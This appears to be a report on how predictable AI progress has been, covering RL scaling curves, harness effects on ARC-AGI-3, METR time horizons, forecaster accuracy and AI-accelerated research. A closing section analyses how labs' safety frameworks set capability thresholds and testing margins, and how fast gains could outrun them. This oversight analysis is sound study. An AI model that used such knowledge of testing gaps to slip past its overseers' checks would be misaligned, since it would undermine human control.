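The ceiling also depends on small technical details. The program that generates a model's answers and the program that trains it calculate slightly different probabilities because of rounding. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise numbers in the network's last layer, the fitted ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. A forecaster could have fitted the earlier curve perfectly and still underestimated what the model could reach by 9 points. Once the team had made its other improvements, though, the same change hardly mattered for this model. Some recipes couldn't be extrapolated at all, including the team's original one, which became unstable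 after about 3,500 GPU-hours.

### Which curve to extend

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, did use a power law. If *L* is the share of problems that a model gets wrong, their formula is

log *L* = −*k* log *C* + *E*,

where *k* is larger for larger models but gradually levels off. From models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, they predicted how efficiently a 72-billion-parameter model would learn, and the prediction was close. The same formula fitted a second family of models well. But taken literally, it implies that errors fall to zero with enough compute, whereas Khatri's formula allows for a ceiling well below 100%. Each formula fits its own team's runs, and they disagree mainly about what happens with far more compute.

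In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-curve with a straight line in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, by which point they had used nearly twice the compute. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps, so it would have been hard to know at that point which to trust. After that, the model trained only on mathematics followed the straight line more closely, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off, as the S-curve predicts.

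Pretraining laws remain useful here. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning to train them on chess puzzles. A model's pretraining loss predicted quite well how it would do after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models that had seen more games also improved faster. A language model for mathematics, with a billion parameters, showed the same pattern. But researchers have to do the reinforcement learning first to find out how pretraining loss relates to later performance. Shen and colleagues also used a straight line instead of an S-curve, because estimating an S-curve's ceiling reliably requires a very long run.

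### Beyond the training problems

These forecasts work best on problems like those in the training data. Cheng and colleagues predicted mathematics scores fairly well, but programming and planning scores less reliably. Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics hardly improved programming or science scores, and that larger models got worse at logic puzzles. When Cheng's team trained models from two families on the same mathematics problems, many scores on other subjects rose in one family and fell in the other.

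A developer could have predicted the gains by sampling many answers from the pretrained model if reinforcement learning only made existing solutions more likely. On BoxNet, a planning task, one of Cheng's models solved 3.8% of problems with a single attempt and 34.0% with 1,024 attempts before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, it solved 9.9% with a single attempt. The 34.0% was evidence that the model could improve, but it was little help in predicting by how much.

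Sampling would also have missed some of the change. On BoxNet, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose to 51.0%. On several mathematics tests that share fell, even though single attempts got better. Shen's team found that on hard chess puzzles, reinforcement learning led the model to choose correct moves it had almost never chosen before, and such rare successes are hard to measure in advance.

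Researchers have done less work on scaling laws for thinking time. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that a single formula extrapolates both a reinforcement-learning curve from a video game and the error rate on competition mathematics as a model writes more thinking tokens. Both tests used data that other researchers had already published, so nobody made these forecasts before the results existed.

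Meta says that reinforcement learning gave "smooth, predictable gains" for Muse Spark, but the length of the model's thinking changed less regularly. Meta's training penalised long thinking. On some tests, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then switched to much shorter reasoning, and later lengthened it again. Meta calls this a phase transition. A developer could have predicted the scores correctly and still been wrong about how much each answer would cost.

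### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. A player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and is scored on how many actions it needs compared with people. When ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. With the foundation's standard harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

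On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. The model's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own context management (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% therefore came from better models, and the remaining 37 points came from the software around GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the difference in July. The standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after every action. The model can still see its past moves and brief notes, but it has to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness also drops the oldest parts. OpenAI's settings keep the private reasoning and summarise a long record instead of cutting it. On the public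 games, they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Anyone who read this in July could have roughly forecast Astra's score. If we treat the scores as success rates, the two settings multiplied Sol's odds of success by about four. The same factor would take Astra from 62.7% to about 87%. This forecast gets the direction right but implies far more failures than ARC Prize found. The table shows Astra's scores at each level of reasoning effort.

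| Thinking effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, more thinking helps a great deal once the model thinks at all, but a little thinking is worse than none. This may be because a model that can't reason privately puts more of its reasoning into the notes, which the harness keeps. With OpenAI's context management, thinking effort makes almost no difference. So a law for thinking time fitted with one harness could be useless with the other.

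The change of harness was planned, in the sense that OpenAI already used both settings in its products and trained its models to work that way. But the company hadn't foreseen how the standard harness would affect its scores, and was "puzzled" when it first saw them.

ARC Prize had predicted part of this. In March, *ARC-AGI-3* forecast significant progress on harnesses during 2026 and expected the most general ideas to end up in developers' own products. But ARC Prize also expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, even in games it could solve. With OpenAI's context management, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

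Some of this ability may have been available before September. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Nvidia built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level, though that doesn't necessarily mean a score of 100%, because the score also depends on the number of actions. Opus 5 scored 30.2% with the standard harness, which left it with a poor memory of its own reasoning. A forecaster who took that score for the model's limit would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

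### Do new methods average out?

One reply is that surprises like these matter little in the long run, because developers find new methods all the time. Suppose they make 25 independent improvements in a year, each making training about 10% more efficient, give or take 10 percentage points. Together, these would make training about ten times as efficient, and in two years out of three the total gain would be between roughly sixfold and fifteenfold. A forecaster could predict this total fairly well without knowing what the improvements would be. If the tenfold gain instead depended on a single method with an even chance of arriving that year, the forecaster would have to guess between a tenfold gain and no gain.

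Broad measures of AI ability give this view some support. Overall indices have risen fairly steadily, although faster since 2024. The Next Web reports that Astra scored 61 at launch on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same score as the model it replaced, although the two differed enormously on ARC-AGI-3. Artificial Analysis introduced a version of the index with harder tasks the next day, so the tie may not hold for other tasks. The limits that Zhang and colleagues estimated also mostly held for later models, even as post-training methods changed.

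Difficult mathematics was the main exception. Zhang's team compared models before and after post-training, and their results may help explain why. Pretrained models were already close to the limit on MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, but far below it in mathematics and following instructions. New post-training methods probably have the most room to help where that gap is large, so a developer could use the gap to judge which forecasts to distrust.

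ARC-AGI-1, the first test in ARC Prize's series, is the clearest case of a break from the earlier trend. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores stayed below 20% for five years while developers greatly increased pretraining compute. In 2024 the winning entry in a competition reached 55.5%, and OpenAI's o3 then made what the survey calls a breakthrough. Extrapolating from the earlier scores would not have predicted either result.

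Both views can be right, because they are about different quantities. An average over many tests can rise steadily while new methods cause jumps on a few of them, much as the loss can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear abruptly. But the averaging argument depends on improvements being independent and of similar size, and the changes described here weren't independent. Prompting a model to reason led to training it to reason, which made it harmful for a harness to discard the reasoning. Improvements that build on each other don't average out as well as unrelated ones. Still, someone who knew about chain-of-thought in 2022 could reasonably have guessed that developers would try to train models to do it, even without knowing when or how well it would work.

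Some researchers think the next large advance will need a more radical change. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working. But it quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who says the field has left an age of scaling and returned to an "age of research". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doesn't expect human-level AI to come from scaling language models alone, and is working on systems that learn how the world behaves by observing it. If they are right, existing curves will be little use in forecasting that advance, because nobody has yet trained the models that would provide the data.

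## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Over the past two years, most forecasters expected AI to improve but underestimated how fast it would. Forecasts based on test scores have been less reliable about work inside AI companies, where models have done much less than some people inferred from those scores.

### Measures that outlast one benchmark

A single benchmark is little use for long-range forecasts, because models soon get nearly everything right and researchers replace it with a harder one. In an example from Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025), someone with speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have estimated the 2015 scores, but could not have guessed from them that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

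METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, puts tasks of very different difficulty on one scale by measuring how long each takes a skilled person. It started with three sets of tasks, mostly in software. The easiest took people between 1 and 30 seconds, and the hardest were research problems on which an expert could spend eight hours. For each model, METR fits a curve that can be written as

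probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the time a person needs and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's *time horizon* is *h*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The same curve gives a horizon for 80% success, which is a quarter of *h* if β is 1. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them.

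The table uses rounded horizons from Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The doubling times are calculated from them.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours | 4 months |
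| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 2 months |

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, or ECI, covers more than software. It combines many benchmarks by giving each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, then choosing the values that best explain the scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))),

where *s* is a constant for each benchmark. A new benchmark can join the scale as long as some models have taken both it and the older ones. According to Epoch, GPT-4 has an ECI of 125.8, o1 142.3, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, 167. The best score therefore rose by about 9 points a year between the first two models, 12 between the next two and 16 between the last two.

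Neither series has had a jump comparable to those in the AI Impacts investigation, but both have become steeper. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best ECI score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

### The change of slope

METR originally estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR published new estimates for 14 of its 33 models, based on a larger set of tasks (METR 2026). Most were within the old margins of error, but the doubling time for models released since 2024 was only 89 days.

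A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year, and one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Extending the two trends for a year gives horizons of roughly 16 and 86 hours. After two years, the forecasts would differ by a factor of 27.

Forecasters using much the same data chose rates in between. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, put the current pace at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounted for a sizable share of compute spending. In their April *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, which implies growth of six to eight times a year. The random-walk model that Farmer and Lafond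 tested on other technologies assumes a constant underlying rate, so it cannot predict such a change in the growth rate.

Part of the pattern may come from the tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task equally harder for AI. It found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30, so moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Most of the rise in time horizon from GPT-4 to o1 falls within that range, while the later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours is above it. If Fithian is right, the models of 2025 and early 2026 improved even faster, relative to earlier models, than their time horizons suggest.

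### Running out of long tasks

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. By early 2026, it had too few tasks that models couldn't do. The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR also had to guess how long many of the longest tasks would take people, because nobody had been timed doing them.

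The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 89 days, that range covers nearly eleven months of progress. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who wrote: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

In March 2026 METR also corrected its calculation, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. That equals about a month of progress at the recent rate, so it matters much less than the shortage of long tasks. When METR later tested Claude Mythos Preview, it could say only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

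METR responded on 20 November with a new set of tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker where a task requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

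### A forecast that looked too low within weeks

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, predicted what the best time horizon would be at the end of the year. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Because recent progress might have been faster, her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February. On 5 March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast from seven weeks earlier was much too conservative. She guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, more than four times her earlier central estimate.

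The measured horizon of 12 hours was half her original median of 24, and its confidence interval contained her whole range of 15 to 40 hours. She relied more on the results for individual tasks. METR had 19 tasks that it thought would take people over eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once, four of them reliably. There were also ten months left for further progress. Her revision seems reasonable, but METR's old tasks could not have shown whether 24 or 100 hours was closer.

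Cotra also doubts that the horizon will stay meaningful for much longer tasks. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a project of several months can usually be split into smaller pieces. If AI agents could divide long projects well enough, a model that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on a project of any length. She thinks this probably won't work fully, but if it works for many projects, forecasters who extend the horizon one doubling at a time will underestimate progress.

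### Panels and surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP, which collects forecasts about AI from experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts and others with what happened. In October, he concluded in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

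The table gives some of the results. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming test.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
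| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more.

He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a value between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged small gains in low test scores. On an S-shaped curve, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecast of another two points the next year will be far too low.

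The leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate progress, though Todd thinks only slightly. He suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, one could have assumed it would take six to 18 months. By that rule, an event could arrive a year later than they said, which is a large error for anyone planning for the next model.

Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Todd's comparison covers a single period of about 18 months, in which several of the measures rose together. Many of the forecasts were too low because progress stayed on the faster trend, so counting each one as separate evidence would exaggerate how much we know.

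### AI 2027

The best-known detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI automates programming and then AI research, and becomes superhuman during 2027. The scenario gives many figures for specific dates, which two of its writers later graded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). For each measure, they calculated the actual pace as a fraction of the predicted pace. If a score rose half as far in a given time as predicted, the pace was 0.5.

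In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. Preliminary figures in July raised this to about 75%. The result depends partly on how they combined the measures. They first averaged within categories, but treating every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% in February.

The scenario's largest overestimates included SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix faults in real software. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, predicting $18 billion a year when the actual figure was about $20 billion. On METR's 80% horizon, progress was at 104% of the pace in a central version of the scenario's forecasting model, but only 66% of the pace on its published graph, which contained an error.

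A scenario that many people considered extreme overestimated the pace of AI progress, but most other forecasts underestimated it by more. Todd points out that the scenario described the single course of events its writers thought most likely, which was earlier than their median forecasts. The writers graded their own predictions, though they published the predictions and results for others to check.

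In February Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had predicted, but evidence published in November pointed the other way. After examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that one of the main pieces of evidence was that test scores, including those of three unreleased models, began rising about twice as fast around October 2025. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

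In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this would put the effect of AI on research five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of such a large effect by November below 4%. They now expect AI that could replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

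It is too early to say which forecast was wrong. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the report convincing, but acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could also fit a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. Outsiders would therefore have had trouble seeing the acceleration even if it was real.

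### A milestone with a date

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September 2026 it announced that it had succeeded. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

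This is a rare case in which a developer named an ability and a date about a year ahead, then reported success on time. But OpenAI measured the result itself, and the definition sets no required success rate or limit on how much help the system may have. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers rarely delegated high-level planning to agents.

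Human interns need help too, so needing help doesn't show that OpenAI missed its target, but it does make the target hard to score. OpenAI would have missed a more specific target, such as a 50% success rate without help on tasks of four to eight hours. *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's later report on its use of agents, estimated that rate at 35% for October.

A loosely defined milestone is also easier to plan for, because the company can focus on tasks its models already do well. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

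### From test tasks to real work

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks that forecasters have been extending the wrong curve. In November, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons with data on how well AI agents do research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the horizons that people infer from test scores were 33 times as long as the one Naam calculated for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for Google. The horizons in *AI 2027*'s trajectory were more than 100 times as long as either.

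METR didn't measure the long horizons in this comparison. They come from converting models' ECI scores into METR horizons, which gives 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September. Naam says this is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI, so that estimate must be about 12 minutes. (The factor of 33 is smaller because it compares the same models on both sides.)

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. If METR's curve also describes OpenAI's tasks, and the two groups of tasks typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the midpoints of their time ranges on a logarithmic scale), the last two rows of the table can be derived from the first two.

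| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The result for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes, even though it extrapolates from long tasks to short ones. His claim that the 80% horizon has grown slowly also seems right. But the 50% horizon in the same data doubled in about five months, not much slower than on METR's tests. OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks over these months without becoming reliable at short ones.

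Using measured horizons also makes the gap smaller. Todd says the best models reached an 80% horizon of 3 hours on METR's tasks in April. That is 11 to 14 times the values in the last row, which is still a large gap but well below 33 times. Even this ratio is approximate, because the models come from different companies.

METR's tasks differ from office work in ways that make them easier. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin, January 2026) lists several, quoting METR's own description. A program must be able to mark the answers, so the tasks are less open-ended and call for fewer value judgements. The model doesn't have to coordinate or compete with other agents, and it rarely has to economise on a limited resource. The success rate of OpenAI's agents also varied greatly with the kind of work, from 79% at monitoring training runs to 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs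 finished models.

Naam responds to three objections: that the ECI may be a poor basis for the comparison, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies he studied, and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. The last objection is especially important at 80% success. If a fifth of the jobs employees give agents can't be done, perhaps because the instructions are wrong or the agent lacks access to a file, even a perfect model would have no 80% horizon. METR avoids most of this problem by checking its test tasks. It isn't clear how many of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, but the 50% horizon is less sensitive to them.

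Another METR experiment supports Naam's general point without relying on company data. It used a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) reports that people spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt. The older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up when METR checked them, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. These gains are progress, but they are far smaller than one would guess from the models' scores on programming tests.

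Naam's figures are an example of the evaluation gap between test results and practical usefulness. They don't show that METR's trend was wrong about METR's tasks. The AI Futures Project had a related concern before Naam published. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to automating a programmer's job, or whether any finite horizon does. They have since preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

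### The direction of error

Since 2024, forecasts of AI test scores and revenue have mostly been too low, while estimates of how well AI does real work, when based on test scores, have been too high. Correcting future forecasts by the same amounts would be risky. The forecasts were too low largely because growth sped up, and a forecaster who permanently adjusts upwards will be too high if growth slows again.

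Errors about particular abilities have been larger than errors about trends. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize, a million-dollar award for solving any of seven famous problems. Their median answer was about 2054, Todd reports. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians haven't yet confirmed it, and doing so could take years. If it is correct, the median answer was about 28 years too late. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

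A forecaster who had applied the old seven-month doubling time to METR's horizon from the start of 2024 would have been off by about a year by the start of 2026. The horizon, like the average loss, averages over many abilities, while a forecast about a Millennium problem depends on one. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus observed in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview was not far off trend on the ECI, despite its leap in hacking.

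In November 2026 OpenAI published evidence on how its models' abilities relate to their pretraining loss. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises the account by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. On OpenAI's main test text, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models became far better at hacking and mathematics, and an upgrade to a model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing mathematical questions one after another. Pachocki says it wasn't obvious beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. Eliezer Yudkowsky put it more strongly: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

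Mowshowitz also notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and then fell quickly. Over the same period, METR's time horizon rose from 4 minutes to 6 hours, so most of that gain must have come from post-training and longer reasoning.

Pachocki expects more new abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. He says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

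## What do safety plans assume about predictability, and has it held?

Several AI companies have published *safety frameworks*, in which they name dangerous abilities in advance and promise to act before a model has them. Each framework sets *capability thresholds*, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. The company tests its models at intervals and adds safeguards, or stops, when a model gets close to a threshold. Because models improve between tests, the company has to act while a model is still some way below the threshold. The faster the ability grows, the wider this margin must be.

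### The margin

If an ability doubles every *T* months and the company tests for it every *m* months, the ability can grow between two tests by a factor of

2^(*m*/*T*).

If the length of the tasks a model can complete doubles every 4 months and the company tests every 6, that length can grow by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, between tests. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. The company then has to set its warning threshold at about 14 hours, because a model just below that level could reach 40 by the next test. If the safeguards take another three months to build, task length can grow 4.8-fold over the full nine months, so the threshold has to be a little over 8 hours.

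The table gives the growth between tests for three doubling times that researchers have estimated for METR's time horizon.

| Doubling time | Test every 3 months | Test every 6 months |
|---|---:|---:|
| 7 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 89 days | 2.0 | 4.1 |

For a company that tested every six months, a twofold margin based on the old seven-month trend would have been large enough under that trend but too small under either of the faster ones.

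The calculation also assumes that the company can measure the ability accurately. If its estimate were as uncertain as METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the central value would be just below the alarm in this example, and the upper end would be far beyond the danger point.

A sudden jump would make this calculation wrong. If one release quadruples the ability overnight, the ability grows about 11-fold over six months instead of 2.8-fold. The company could widen its margin to allow for this, but it would have to guess the size of the jump, and a very wide margin would lead it to treat many harmless models as dangerous.

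### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, measured its safety margin in *effective compute*, which counts improvements in training efficiency as extra compute. Anthropic was to test after every fourfold increase, and at least every three months, using tests that left a sixfold buffer below the threshold. A model that had just passed would therefore still need 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach the threshold when the next test came.

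An interval measured in compute has the advantage of taking less time when progress speeds up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which compute and efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate it quadruples every 7.6 months, and at double that rate every 3.8 months. The three-month limit was meant to cover improvements in post-training and tools, which may need little extra compute.

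In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer because it couldn't confidently predict how large the buffer should be. It also extended the three-month limit to six months, since the shorter deadline had pushed teams to test often rather than well. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it never designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer, and relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that it might need quantitative predictions in future. Anthropic was relying on smooth improvement because it couldn't forecast. The sixfold buffer was ambitious in any case, since the method that Snell and colleagues tested could forecast the start of an ability at most 4.3 times ahead in compute.

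Anthropic's current version, in force since 8 July 2026, has neither a compute interval nor a numerical buffer. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. It doesn't have to forecast when a model will cross a threshold, and it says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed one.

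One threshold does refer to expected progress. Anthropic will treat AI research as dangerously automated if it observes or expects AI to advance at twice the earlier rate, AI's own contribution is a plausible cause, and further acceleration is likely. Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February and says the threshold has been hard to put into practice. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace had about doubled puts the company roughly at the threshold.

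Anthropic's response at a threshold has also become harder to predict. It used to promise not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Since February it has promised to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over them, though it says it might pause in others. It also publishes a list of safety goals, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that these aren't hard commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the change broke promises that people had based important decisions on.

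### OpenAI's rules and the European code

Forecasting was a central part of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). OpenAI planned to test its models whenever effective compute more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. A Preparedness team would forecast changes in risk and report every month, because safeguards such as better security take time to build. In one example scenario, the team discovers a better way to prompt models and calculates that the next model will reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking risk, within six months. OpenAI then stops developing that model until safeguards are in place.

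The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies less on forecasts. OpenAI tests every leading model before release, and it tests agents for internal use if they are a substantial advance. If it forecasts that a model could be dangerous during development, it also tests that model before training ends. The second version drops the rule about doubling compute. OpenAI explains that progress in reasoning lets it release better models more often and with less training, so it needs automated tests that can keep up. Smaller updates need testing if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability, which depends on someone noticing the gain.

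*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, August 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, has the most explicit forecasting duty. The code is voluntary, but both companies have signed it. Signatories with the most capable models must define levels of risk and estimate when they will have a model above the highest level they have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but they must explain their assumptions and leave a safety margin for improvements made after testing.

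### What OpenAI foresaw about Astra

OpenAI gave about two months' public notice of its first "High" model in hacking. "High" means roughly that a model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that its models' scores on a set of hacking exercises rose from 27% in August to 76% in November. OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach High, so it didn't need to know in advance which one would. In February, it treated a model as having reached that level.

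The exercises were of little use for the next threshold, though. The rise from 27% to 76% multiplied the odds of success by more than eight. The same increase in the odds again would bring the score to 96%, where the test can hardly distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one.

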